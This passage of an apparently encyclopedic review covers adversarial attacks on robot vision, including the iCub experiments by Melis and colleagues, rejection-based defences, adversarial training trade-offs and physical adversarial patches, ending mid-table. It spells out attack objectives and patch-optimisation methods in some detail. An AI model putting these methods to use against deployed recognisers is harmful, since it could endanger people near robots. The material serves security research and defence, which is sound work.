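This reversal does not conflict with the inclusion argument, because neither attack was judged by the label it produced. The labels exist only in the substitute classifier. GCNv2 outputs points and descriptions of them and does not assign classes. Targeting "teapot" in one frame and "violin" in the next only generates different noise. Gkeka and colleagues explain that the noise moves the distinctive points to different places in successive frames, which disrupts the matching. Varying the label probably helps for the same reason. Replacing the substitute with either of two other classifiers gave very similar results, which suggests that its particular labels matter little.

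The comparison also changes both the goal and the algorithm at once. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, while projected gradient descent may use less of it, which could explain why the error-generic attack did more damage at large budgets. However, Gkeka and colleagues found that the two algorithms had similar effects when both were error-generic, which weakens this explanation. The advantage at the smallest budget is also uncertain, because the position errors there were close to those without an attack and the system behaved erratically. When the researchers altered only the parts of the frame containing objects, the system lost track in 91.9% of one video's frames at a budget of 0.005 but in none at 0.05.

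An error-specific attack on SLAM would aim for a particular wrong position, such as two metres to the left of the real one, and would succeed only if the robot estimated that it was there. Both attacks by Gkeka and colleagues were error-generic with respect to the robot's estimated position, since any sufficiently wrong position counted as a success.

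## The iCub experiments

The iCub's recogniser returns a class name, so an attacker can aim for any wrong name or a particular one. Melis and colleagues tried both in 2017 on images from the robot's camera. They reported being the first to show that adversarial examples work against a robot's vision system. They considered such errors more worrying in a robot's software than in other software because a robot has direct physical contact with people.

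### The iCubWorld images

The pictures come from iCubWorld, a project that the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia and the University of Genoa started in 2013 to measure how well the iCub recognises objects. The project has released four collections, the largest covering 200 objects. Melis and colleagues used a smaller one, iCubWorld28, which contains four each of cups, plates, soaps, sponges, sprayers, laundry detergents and dishwashing detergents. On each of four days, a teacher showed the robot every object twice, once for training images and once for test images, for up to 20 seconds each time.

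Published counts of the images differ. Pasquale and colleagues, who collected them, give 220 images per showing and about 50,000 in total. The project's website gives about 150 per showing, which makes about 33,600 in total. Melis and colleagues give approximately 20,000, which is closer to the size of the training half or the test half alone. The difference hardly matters for the attacks, which used only 100 training and 100 test images of each object.

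The iCub has great difficulty telling one cup from another, so Melis and colleagues also tested a reduced set, iCubWorld7, with one object of each kind.

Even without an attacker, small changes in light and surroundings can cause many errors. Pasquale and colleagues trained the recogniser on 100 images per object from the first day. It was 67.7% accurate on that day's test images and 67.2% on the fourth day's, but 41.9% on the second day's and 37.2% on the third day's. When they trained it on 25 images per object from each of the four days, accuracy was between 68% and 73% on every day. Accuracy measured on one day can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another.

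### How Melis and colleagues ran the attacks

Melis and colleagues rebuilt the recogniser from CaffeNet and a new last stage. For that stage they used support vector machines (SVMs) instead of the least squares method chosen by the iCub's designers. SVMs are trained to leave the widest possible gap between each class and the rest. One version was linear, another used an RBF kernel to produce curved boundaries, and a third could reject suspicious images.

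To check the linear version, they trained and tested it on random sets of 2 to 28 objects, with 300 sets of each size. Its accuracy was almost identical to what Pasquale and colleagues had reported for least squares, and the RBF version did about as well, so changing the method made little difference to ordinary recognition.

The attack experiments used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of each object, giving 2,800 test images for the larger set and 700 for the smaller one. Each run of 100 images covers roughly ten seconds of one object turning in the teacher's hand, so neighbouring images are nearly the same. The 700 test images are therefore much less informative than 700 unrelated photographs would be.

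The attacks were white-box and computed a separate alteration for each image, at ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 250. Melis and colleagues averaged the error-specific results over different target classes and splits of the data into training and test images. They do not report the number of repetitions or the step size.

### How accuracy fell

As the budget grew, accuracy fell at a similar rate for the linear and RBF classifiers. Melis and colleagues published these results only as curves, one set for each goal and each set of objects, and did not state the accuracy at any particular budget in the text.

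The similar decline suggests that curved boundaries gave the robot little protection, which fits the 2013 finding that nonlinear classifiers are also easy to evade. But the two classifiers may not have been very different, because an RBF classifier behaves almost like a linear one when γ, the constant in its kernel, is very small. Melis and colleagues tried values of γ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, but did not report it.

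Because the attack makes only one attempt per image, a stronger one could have reduced accuracy further at the same budget.

The error-specific curves are harder to interpret because they show accuracy, which gives only an upper limit on the target hit rate. On the 28-object set, this limit is loose even at small budgets, because the original recogniser, trained on the same number of images per object, was wrong about a third of the time before any attack.

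Melis and colleagues also do not say what they did with test images that already belonged to the target class. On an image of a cup, an attack aimed at "cup" only raises the recogniser's confidence in the correct label. If they kept these images in the test, accuracy would probably not fall much below one in seven (14%) on the seven-object set, or about 4% on the 28-object set, however large the budget. The error-specific curve could then level off above the error-generic one for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of reaching a target.

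The study's only direct evidence that the attack can make the classifier assign a chosen label is one example, which Melis and colleagues show at several perturbation budgets.

### The detergent that became a cup

The example attack starts from an image of laundry-detergent3, one of the four laundry detergents, and targets cup3. At a budget of 100, the recogniser still classified the image correctly. At 250 and 500, it classified the image as cup3. The attack met the strict definition of an error-specific attack because it caused the image to be classified as a particular one of the four cups in the set.

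An ℓ2 distance is easier to picture as a root-mean-square change, which is the distance divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. This is how much each value would change if the alteration were spread evenly. For an iCub image the divisor is √49,152, or about 222:

| ℓ2 distance | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels out of 255 | What happened at this distance |
|---|---|---|
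| 10 | 0.045 | Used to test the stability of the deep features |
| 100 | 0.45 | The detergent was still a detergent |
| 150–200 | 0.7–0.9 | Changes became barely visible |
| 250 | 1.1 | The detergent became a cup |
| 500 | 2.3 | The detergent was still a cup |

The row on visibility comes from Biggio and Roli, who reprinted the example and noted that the figures depend on image size. They estimate that the alteration at 250 is just large enough to see. Melis and colleagues call the noise barely perceptible in one place and slightly noticeable in another, but did not test this on viewers.

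These conversions assume pixel values from 0 to 255. Melis and colleagues do not state the range for the experiment, but the distances confirm this assumption. If the values ran from 0 to 1, as they do in some software, no two iCub images could be more than 222 apart, so a distance of 250 or 500 would be impossible.

The size of the attacked images is less certain. Melis and colleagues describe them as 128 × 128 pixels, but the axes on the published images run past 200. They may have enlarged the images before the attack, since CaffeNet's standard input is 227 × 227 pixels. In that case, the attack would have spread the changes over about three times as many pixel values, and the root-mean-square change at a distance of 250 would have been only 0.64 grey levels.

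Melis and colleagues also give a puzzling figure of 290.03 for the smallest distance at which the attack made the classifier label the detergent a cup, although in their own example it did so at 250. They may have used a different image of the same bottle, or the search for the smallest change may have missed a better solution. Either way, the true minimum for the image in the example is no more than 250. When they confined the changes to the bottle's label, to simulate a sticker, the distance rose to about 2,226 and the noise was easier to see.

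### Why small changes have large effects

To find out why the recogniser is so easy to fool, Melis and colleagues measured how far small changes to an image move its deep features. They added random noise to each training image, scaled so that the noisy image was at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, and computed the distance between the two images' deep features. They then repeated this with adversarial noise of the same size. Random noise moved the features by 0.022 on average (standard deviation 0.002), while adversarial noise moved them by 2.386 (standard deviation 0.386), about 108 times as far.

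Both kinds of noise were far too small for a practical attack. At a distance of 10, an evenly spread change alters each value by 0.045 grey levels, and saving the image as whole numbers would erase it. The test is therefore informative about the network but doesn't show what an attacker could do with an image file.

Part of the difference comes from the number of values in an image. Consider a system that multiplies each of the 49,152 values by a weight and adds up the results. Random noise has little effect on the total because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If the noise follows the pattern of the weights, every change pushes the total the same way, and the effect is typically about √49,152, or 222, times as large. This ratio is twice CaffeNet's, even though the system is perfectly smooth.

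CaffeNet computes 4,096 features, however, so it could respond to many different patterns of noise. If it were linear and responded equally strongly in 4,096 independent directions, well-chosen noise would move the features only about 3.5 times as far as random noise (√(49,152/4,096)). The measured ratio of 108 means CaffeNet is far more sensitive in a few directions than in most others. An attacker can find those directions from the gradient but is very unlikely to find them by chance.

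Melis and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that images lie very close to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction. The test alone does not show this, because whether 2.386 is a large movement depends on how far apart the features of a cup and a detergent normally are, which they do not report. Their detergent withstood an attack with a budget of 100, ten times the distance in the test, so it was probably farther from the boundary with cup3 than the test might suggest.

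Two results give better evidence that the main weakness is in CaffeNet rather than the last stage. The linear and RBF classifiers used the same deep features and failed at similar rates. Biggio and Roli add that at large budgets, the deep features of an altered image become indistinguishable from those of real images of the target class, even though the picture looks nothing like the target. If an altered detergent has the same features as a real cup, any last stage that recognises the cup will also classify the detergent as a cup. Retraining the last stage, the only part the iCub updates, cannot fix this.

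### From image files to a working robot

Melis and colleagues altered images that the iCub had collected beforehand and tested the recogniser on the altered files. No robot took part in the attacks, so they did not observe an iCub tell its teacher the wrong name for an object or pick up the wrong one.

They also did not print or build an adversarial object. They cite work by others showing that adversarial images still fool a recogniser after being printed and photographed, and that specially made glasses can fool face recognition. That evidence makes a physical attack on the iCub plausible, but an altered bottle would also have to fool the robot while it cropped the image itself, the light changed, and the teacher turned the bottle. Except in the sticker simulation, the attacks could also alter the background, which someone with access only to the bottle cannot do.

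The robot can also combine its answers over several frames, whereas Melis and colleagues scored each image separately. Pasquale and colleagues give a formula for the benefit. If the recogniser is right in a share A of frames, and errors in different frames are independent, the probability that more than half of w frames are right is:

P = Σ C(w, k) Aᵏ (1 − A)ʷ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than w/2

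C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of w. With A = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time for three frames and 97% for 21 frames. In practice the benefit is smaller, because consecutive frames resemble each other and tend to share errors.

The same formula shows that voting stops helping once an attack pushes accuracy below one half. With A = 0.3, the true name has a majority only 22% of the time for three frames and 3% for 21 frames. An error-generic attack may produce "plate" in one frame and "sponge" in the next, so that no wrong name has a majority. If the robot accepted the most common name without requiring a majority, the true name could even come first with 30% of the votes. But an error-specific attack that produces its target name in the other 70% of frames gives that name a majority. An error-specific attack could therefore be more effective than an error-generic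 one against a robot that votes, provided the attacker can cause the chosen error often enough. Nobody appears to have tested this on the iCub.

Melis and colleagues also assume white-box access, which favours the attacker. An attacker who did not know the weights of the robot's last stage would need a substitute, and they did not test one. CaffeNet is also based on a network from 2012. Melis and colleagues argue that instability is a general problem of deep networks, but the budgets in their experiment apply only to CaffeNet and would probably differ for a newer network.

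In *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Demontis (2018), who co-authored the study, questions whether anyone would want to carry out such attacks. Criminals profit directly from fooling malware detectors, but Demontis considers it very unlikely that attackers have a similar financial motive in most computer vision. This judgement concerns the risk in 2018, when few machines acted on visual input without human supervision, and has no bearing on whether the attacks work.

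### Replications and related work

No one appears to have independently replicated the iCub attacks, or to have attacked the iCubWorld images since. Demontis's thesis has a chapter on the iCub, but it reprints the 2017 experiment.

The experiments have not been replicated, although the data are available. Melis and Sotgiu's *Source code for secml.data.loader.c_dataloader_icubworld* downloads iCubWorld28 and prepares it for experiments. By default it loads the fourth day's images, and for the seven-object set it takes the third object of each kind, including laundry-detergent3 and cup3. A replication could fill the largest gap in the original results by reporting how often the error-specific attack produced the target class.

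Two later papers on related attacks cite the iCub study. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tests attacks that use one pattern for many images, on a set of traffic signs and another set related to robotics. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) deals with recognisers that use depth as well as colour.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026) goes further than the iCub study by examining what a household robot does after a sticker with misleading text has confused it. The researchers wanted to show that the robot would carry the wrong object to its destination. In the most common failure, which occurred in 860 runs (71.7%), the robot never found the object it was looking for and so did not try to pick anything up. The researchers excluded those runs from their analysis of the attack because they could not be sure that the sticker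 had caused the failure.

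## Rejecting suspicious images and other defences

Retraining the last stage of the iCub's recogniser cannot help once an altered picture of a detergent has the same deep features as a real cup. Many adversarial images don't match a real object's features that closely, though, and a robot could catch those by refusing to name anything too unlike its training images. Melis and colleagues added such a rule to the recogniser in 2017, and later work extended it to more layers of the network and to cameras that measure depth. Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the network itself.

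### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

The training images occupy very little of the 4,096-dimensional space of deep features, but an ordinary classifier assigns a class to every point in that space. An adversarial image is a blind-spot example if its features lie far from all the training data, and an indistinguishable example if they lie among the features of real images of another class.

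Melis and colleagues regard blind-spot examples as a weakness of the classifier, because a different classifier could leave the empty regions of feature space unassigned. They regard indistinguishable examples as a weakness of the features, because any rule that rejected the altered detergent image would also reject images of the real cup.

The same attack can produce both: a small budget tends to give blind-spot examples, and a larger one indistinguishable examples.

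### How the last stage can answer "unknown"

A linear score keeps growing as the features move away from the boundary, even where there are no data. In a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the influence of the training images fades with distance, and far from all of them only the constant b_k remains. If b_k is negative, every score there is negative, and the robot can use this as a warning:

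c* = arg max_k f_k(x) if the highest score is above 0; otherwise "unknown"

A hypothetical recogniser has a single deep feature z and two training images, a cup at z = 0 and a detergent at z = 3. The linear scores are 1.5 − z for cup and z − 1.5 for detergent. The RBF scores are exp(−z²) − exp(−(z − 3)²) − 0.2 for cup and exp(−(z − 3)²) − exp(−z²) − 0.2 for detergent.

| z | Linear: cup, detergent | RBF: cup, detergent | Answer of the RBF version |
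|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0.8, −1.2 | cup |
| 1.5 | 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 | unknown |
| 3 | −1.5, 1.5 | −1.2, 0.8 | detergent |
| 6 | −4.5, 4.5 | −0.2, −0.2 | unknown |

At z = 6, the linear classifier's detergent score for the image is three times its score for the real detergent, although nothing in its training data resembles the image. The RBF version rejects this image and the one halfway between the two classes, where the evidence is ambiguous.

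Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, show the same contrast on a two-dimensional data set with three classes. An ordinary network, set to reject any point it classified with a probability below 0.9, rejected only ambiguous points and stayed confident in regions with no data. With an RBF output layer, the same network could also reject points in the empty regions. They trained the whole network together with this layer, which encourages each class to form a compact cluster, whereas the iCub defence leaves the network unchanged.

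### Results on the iCub images

Melis and colleagues call their rejecting recogniser SVM-adv. They tested it against error-generic and error-specific attacks, and again reported the results only as curves. In most tests, its accuracy fell more slowly than that of the linear and RBF versions without rejection. An attacker therefore needed a larger change to the image for the same effect, but could still succeed.

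The accuracy of SVM-adv rose at the smallest budgets. The way "unknown" answers were counted could explain this on its own, but Melis and colleagues suggest that even a slight change moves the features into a blind spot, so the robot rejects more images. They do not report the rejection rate at each budget, which would show whether they are right. Later tests of the same defence on other images found that the rejection rate does rise at first, which supports their explanation.

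A stricter threshold on the seven-object set, chosen so that each class's classifier missed 5% more of its own objects, made the recogniser considerably more resistant to attack. It added at most about five errors per hundred unaltered images to the many the robot already made.

### What rejection does to each goal

It helps to treat "unknown" as an extra class, numbered 0, whose score is always equal to the rejection threshold θ. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, use this device to write an objective for an attacker who knows about the defence. With s_k for the score of class k, the error-generic attacker minimises

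Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max_{j ∉ {0, y}} s_j(x′)

The second term excludes class 0. Otherwise, the attacker could lower Ω by getting the image rejected, when the goal is to have it mistaken for something else. The original iCub objective already has this form because it compares only the known classes.

Leaving out class 0 removes the reward for rejection but adds no penalty for it. Suppose the true class is cup and θ is 0. One altered image scores −1.2 for cup and −0.1 for plate, so Ω is −1.1. Another scores −0.5 for cup and 0.3 for plate, so Ω is −0.8. The attacker would prefer the first image, even though the robot rejects it and calls the second a plate. If the larger of s_y and θ replaces s_y, Ω becomes 0.1 for the first image and −0.3 for the second, so the attacker would prefer the second.

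An error-specific attacker with target t maximises s_t(x′) − max_{l ≠ t} s_l(x′). Here the maximum must include class 0, because the target's score has to exceed the threshold as well as the score of every other class.

Rejecting suspicious images probably makes error-generic attacks closer in difficulty to error-specific ones. An error-generic attacker can normally stop just past the nearest decision boundary, even if no real images have features near that point. If the robot rejects such images, the attacker has to keep altering the image until its features resemble those of real images from some other class. An error-specific attacker who wants a confident answer already aims for such a region. The error-generic attacker can still choose whichever class is easiest to reach.

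Some attackers may want the rejection itself. If a robot stops work or calls for its teacher whenever it answers "unknown", someone who wants to disrupt it can run an error-specific attack with class 0 as the target, maximising

θ − max_{k ≥ 1} s_k(x′)

This attacker succeeds when slight changes to images make the robot reject more of them, even though those changes raise its measured accuracy. The defence may therefore make the robot harder to deceive but easier to stop. Melis and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and neither did the later studies of rejection described below, which tested only error-generic attacks.

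### Checking several layers

Sotgiu and colleagues argue that the last layer is a poor place to look for adversarial images, because there they become indistinguishable from real ones after only small changes. Their defence, Deep Neural Rejection, examines three layers:

1. An RBF support vector machine on each of the three layers gives the image one score per class.
2. A fourth support vector machine receives all these scores, 30 of them if there are ten classes, and computes the final score of each class.
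3. If no final score exceeds θ, the system rejects the image.

An attacker now has to make the image look normal at several layers at once. Sotgiu and colleagues trained the fourth machine on the first three machines' scores for images those three had not been trained on, so that it would not rely on overconfident scores.

They compared Deep Neural Rejection with the iCub defence and an undefended network on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Both defences rejected 10% of unaltered images. The attack used the objective above. At each step, it tried a series of step sizes, each double the last, and kept the best. As the changes to the images grew, accuracy fell more slowly with either defence than without one, and Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than the iCub defence. On CIFAR-10, the iCub defence rejected more images at ℓ2 distances between 0.1 and 1, but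 it misclassified more of those it accepted. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 4.6 levels out of 255. With larger changes, both defences failed because the altered images had become indistinguishable from genuine ones at every layer the defences examined.

### Making rejection cheaper

An RBF support vector machine compares each new image with its support vectors, the training images it uses as reference points. There can be thousands of them, which is a burden for a robot with limited hardware. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces each support vector machine with a small RBF network that has a fixed number of reference points. Training can place each point wherever it is most useful, rather than only at a training image, and give it its own width, so the network needs fewer of them.

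| Defence and images | Reference points: original | Reference points: FADER | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: FADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCub defence, digits | 736 | 10 | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, digits | 14,567 | 560 | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| iCub defence, CIFAR-10 | 5,257 | 100 | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, CIFAR-10 | 25,555 | 1,000 | 91.3% | 89.2% |

The totals for Deep Neural Rejection are the sums of the counts for its parts, and they give a roughly 26-fold reduction on both sets of images. Crecchi and colleagues report 20-fold and 28-fold reductions because two of their printed totals do not match the counts. The accuracies are for unaltered images and evidently ignore rejection, since the threshold again rejected 10% of those images. Under attack, the smaller versions were about as robust as the originals.

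The study also casts some doubt on the earlier results for Deep Neural Rejection. Crecchi and colleagues found that their attack often got stuck inside the rejection region, where the gradient is close to zero. They avoided this by computing the gradient on a copy of the defence with a smaller γ, which extends the influence of each reference point. Sotgiu and colleagues do not mention such a step, so their curves may overstate how robust their defence is.

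In another test, the attacker knew nothing of the defence. Accuracy on the digits fell as the changes to the images grew, then rose again for the largest changes. These moved the features past the other class into an empty region of feature space, where the defences rejected them.

### Colour and depth

A camera that measures depth gives a robot a second source of evidence, which might be expected to make it harder to fool. Yang Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Their recogniser, RCFusion, passes the colour image through one network and the depth image through another. It combines the outputs of corresponding layers into a single list of 100 features, from which it chooses a class. Depth improved accuracy on both of their data sets:

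| Input | Household objects in 51 categories | Cluttered indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Colour only | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Depth only | 82.0% | 40.4% |

However, it gave little protection. An error-generic attack that altered only the colour image reduced accuracy to zero with a small budget, just as an attack on both images did. An attack on the depth image alone needed a much larger change.

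Attacking colour alone is enough because RCFusion merges colour and depth features before it decides, without checking whether they agree. A large shift in the colour features can therefore outweigh correct depth features. To explain why colour features shift so easily, Zheng and colleagues measured how similar the layers of each network are to one another. The depth network's layers were more alike, from which they infer that it computes a simpler, smoother function. This explanation is a conjecture, since they did not test whether changing the similarity of the layers changes sensitivity. Relying on depth alone isn't a good solution either, because a ball and an orange have the same shape.

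Their defence compares the 100 features of a new image with the average features of the class that RCFusion has chosen. If the distance E(x) between them exceeds a threshold β, it rejects the image. They set β so that it rejects 10% of unaltered images. This rule gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because the outcome jumps from accept to reject at β. For an attack that knows of the defence, they therefore replaced the jump with a steep curve:

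s_reject(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−30(E(x) − β)))

They also multiplied the score of every known class by 1 − s_reject. Inside the rejection region, these scores and the margin between them shrink towards zero, so the attacker gains nothing by moving an image there. This supplies the penalty that the objective for Deep Neural Rejection lacks.

Against this attack, the defended RCFusion's accuracy still fell to zero, but only under larger perturbations than without the defence. When the attacker could alter only a square patch of the colour image, accuracy first rose and then fell as the patch grew, much as it did on the iCub. The same defence added little to a plain colour network.

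Zheng and colleagues also found their defence more effective than adversarial training, which improved RCFusion only slightly. The comparison favours rejection, because a rejected image counts as correct and the adversarially trained model could not reject images.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters the features themselves, so in principle it can also deal with indistinguishable examples. It replaces each training image x_i with the most damaging version an attacker could make within a budget ε, and adjusts the network's weights to

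minimise (1/n) Σ_i max L(y_i, x̃_i)

The maximum is over all images x̃_i within distance ε of x_i. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class y_i a low probability. In practice, the training program alters each batch of images to increase the current network's loss, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The program repeats this thousands of times, so it usually uses a quick attack of one or a few gradient steps.

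The inner maximum is an error-generic attack, since it lowers the probability of the true class regardless of which wrong class gains. If training succeeded completely, the network would classify every image within the budget correctly, so no error-specific attack could work either. But a network that has learned only to resist attacks that make it label detergents as cups may still label them as plates. An example of this risk is the ImageNet model that looked stronger than another against random targets but was no stronger against a thorough error-generic attack.

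In practice, adversarial training falls well short of complete success, so it protects only partially. A model's accuracy under the strongest error-generic attack still sets an upper limit on the target hit rate, but the studies of adversarial training in robots did not measure how far below that limit the rate falls.

### What adversarial training costs a robot

Networks trained this way usually become less accurate on unaltered images. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured what this does to a working robot. Their robot follows a person at a distance of about a metre, and the person switches it on and off with gestures. A ResNet-50 network classifies each camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle". They trained it with three budgets, measured as the largest change to any pixel value out of 255, and ran the robot through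 seven scenarios:

| Training budget | Accuracy on altered training images | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures that switched the robot on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% (unaltered) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The robot did as well with a perturbation budget of 1 as with ordinary training. With a budget of 2, still too small a change for a person to see, it misread nine times as many gestures, and the errors were spread across all seven scenarios. In TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner points out that two networks with the same error rate can differ in safety, because a robot can often survive scattered mistakes but may crash after several in a row.

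These trials measured only how much the defence harmed normal performance, since nobody attacked the robot. The second column also suggests that the network gained very little robustness in return, since an accuracy of 32.5% is no better than guessing among three classes. One likely reason is that Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers, so the network kept most of its unstable features, as the iCub's recogniser does.

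They also trained a second network, which steers the robot using laser distance measurements. Their training method gives a mathematical guarantee and teaches the network never to choose "forward" when an obstacle is less than 20 centimetres away. A network trained without this method completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive towards an object 10 centimetres in front of it. Networks with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none of the scenarios.

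Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, asked whether newer methods had changed the picture, and tested 456 models. This time they retrained all layers of the gesture network and collected new test images. The column on attacks shows accuracy on validation images with changes of up to 8 levels:

| Network and training | Accuracy on new, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
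|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, budget 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, budget 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Weight perturbation adds adversarial noise to the network's weights during training, as well as to the images. Lechner and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The model in the last row of their table does not fit this conclusion. Compared with the most accurate ordinary network, it is about five percentage points less accurate on unaltered images and almost 89 points more accurate under attack. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because they tested the model with a fairly simple gradient attack. With 304 million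 parameters, the model may also be too large for some robots.

The conclusion fits their driving experiment much better, in which a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in summer and winter conditions like those in the training data. No network drove safely with large training budgets, and none of the adversarially trained networks coped with autumn or night. For a robot that works in changing light, that loss could matter more than resistance to attacks, which may never happen.

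### Rejection and adversarial training together

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) retested the iCub defence and Deep Neural Rejection with AutoAttack, a much stronger attack than the original studies used. It also proposed a new defence, Multi-Shield, which uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find which of several descriptions, such as "Picture of a parrot", fits the image best. Multi-Shield rejects the image if CLIP's result differs from the image classifier's. An error-generic attacker then has to make both models produce the same wrong class, which makes the task more like an error-specific one.

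The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows of the defence and may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Rejected images count as correct.

| Classifier | No rejection | iCub defence | Deep Neural Rejection | Multi-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial training, model C2 | 59.9% | 59.2% | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial training, model C5 | 52.9% | 49.3% | 50.8% | 58.9% |
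| Adversarial training, model C6 | 65.6% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 66.9% |

Small differences mean little, because Villani and colleagues measured the first column on all 10,000 test images and the others on samples of 1,000. The two older defences fail completely on a classifier with ordinary training. On adversarially trained classifiers, nearly all the robustness comes from the training, and the older defences add almost nothing or slightly reduce it. But when the attacker ignores the defence, Deep Neural Rejection scores 96.1% on the classifier with ordinary training.

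For a robot like the iCub, these results favour replacing CaffeNet with an adversarially trained network over adding a rejection rule to the last stage. Multi-Shield could add some protection, but it depends on class names that CLIP can interpret. Villani and colleagues warn that it may struggle with labels such as "Class 1", and a robot that has to tell cup1 from cup3 has the same problem. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested either approach on the iCubWorld images, or on a working robot against an attacker who knows its defences.

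## Stickers, patches and object detectors

Every attack on the iCub changed pixel values in an image file. An attacker who can reach only the object, for example to put a sticker on a detergent bottle, has much less control. The sticker fills a small part of the picture, a printer has to reproduce its colours, and the robot's camera records it at distances, angles and light levels that vary. Researchers call such a sticker an adversarial patch. The term also covers a bounded region of an image file in which the attacker can usually change the pixels freely, so the main limit is the size of the patch.

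### What printing and photography do to a patch

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an adversarial patch's effect remains after printing. They computed error-generic patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and tested them on two object detectors. The detectors' average confidence in the correct label was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image file, and 0.90 with the same patch printed and stuck on the object. At the common confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches never did. On the potted plant, the printed patch slightly raised both detectors' confidence.

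Biton and colleagues give two reasons why printed patches can fail. Printing changes the colours, even on a printer that costs about 35,000 US dollars, and camera images fluctuate. About 78% of the pixels differed between photographs of the same motionless scene taken 30 seconds apart. The colours are probably the bigger problem, since random noise barely changed the deep features of the iCub's network. To address both problems, the researchers projected the pattern onto the real object and adjusted it according to what the camera recorded. The projection hid a cup from the detector, whereas a printed patch had left it fully visible, but the method needs a stationary object and works best on light surfaces.

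### Averaging over many views

A patch that works in only one photograph is of little use against a moving robot. The usual remedy is expectation over transformations, which optimises the patch for its average effect over many simulated views. Let p be the patch, τ a random transformation such as a change of size, angle or brightness, and A(x, p, τ) the image that results from placing the transformed patch in scene x. As before, the loss L is high when the model gives a class a low probability. The two goals become:

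- **Error-generic:** choose p to maximise E[L(y, A(x, p, τ))], where y is the true class.
- **Error-specific:** choose p to minimise E[L(t, A(x, p, τ))], where t is the target class.

E stands for the average over scenes and transformations. In practice, the program draws a few of each at random and follows the average gradient. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ranges, including rotations of up to 15 degrees and sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. Many attacks also penalise colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras tend to lose.

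The error-specific goal is stricter for a patch than for a single image, because the patch has to produce the same label in every view. An error-generic patch can produce "plate" from nearby and "sponge" from farther away.

A patch can have a high average margin across views and still fail in most of them. Suppose one patch gives the target class a margin Ω of 3 at close range but −0.5 at two greater distances, while another gives 0.4 at all three. The first has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.4, but it produces the target class at only one distance.

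Making one patch work everywhere also weakens it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes patches for vehicle roofs, designed to stop a model from outlining the vehicles correctly in simulated aerial images. Separate patches, each fitted to one of 24 images using only printable colours, succeeded on all 24. A single printable patch meant for every vehicle, altitude and position succeeded on 10. The separate patches did not have to survive simulated printing or a change of view, so their success rate is an upper limit.

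### The iCub's simulated sticker

When Melis and colleagues confined their error-specific attack to the detergent's label, the ℓ2 distance needed rose from about 290 to about 2,226. If the label filled a tenth of a 128 × 128 image, the root-mean-square change within the label would be about 32 grey levels out of 255, compared with 1.3 for the attack on the whole image.

They never printed this simulated sticker. They also did not average over views, so a printed copy might have worked from only one angle. They describe the effects of printing and photography as irrelevant, but measurements by Biton and colleagues contradict this, at least for patches on detectors.

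### Missed and invented objects

The iCub's basic recogniser only names a cropped image, whereas a detector receives the whole frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Software then discards low-confidence boxes and duplicate boxes for the same object. A detector can therefore miss an object, report one that does not exist, or give an object the wrong label. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) call attacks that cause these errors hiding, creating and altering, respectively.

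These errors fit the two definitions if "no object" counts as one more class:

| Error | Error-generic goal | Error-specific goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The detector calls the detergent anything else. | The detector calls the detergent a cup. |
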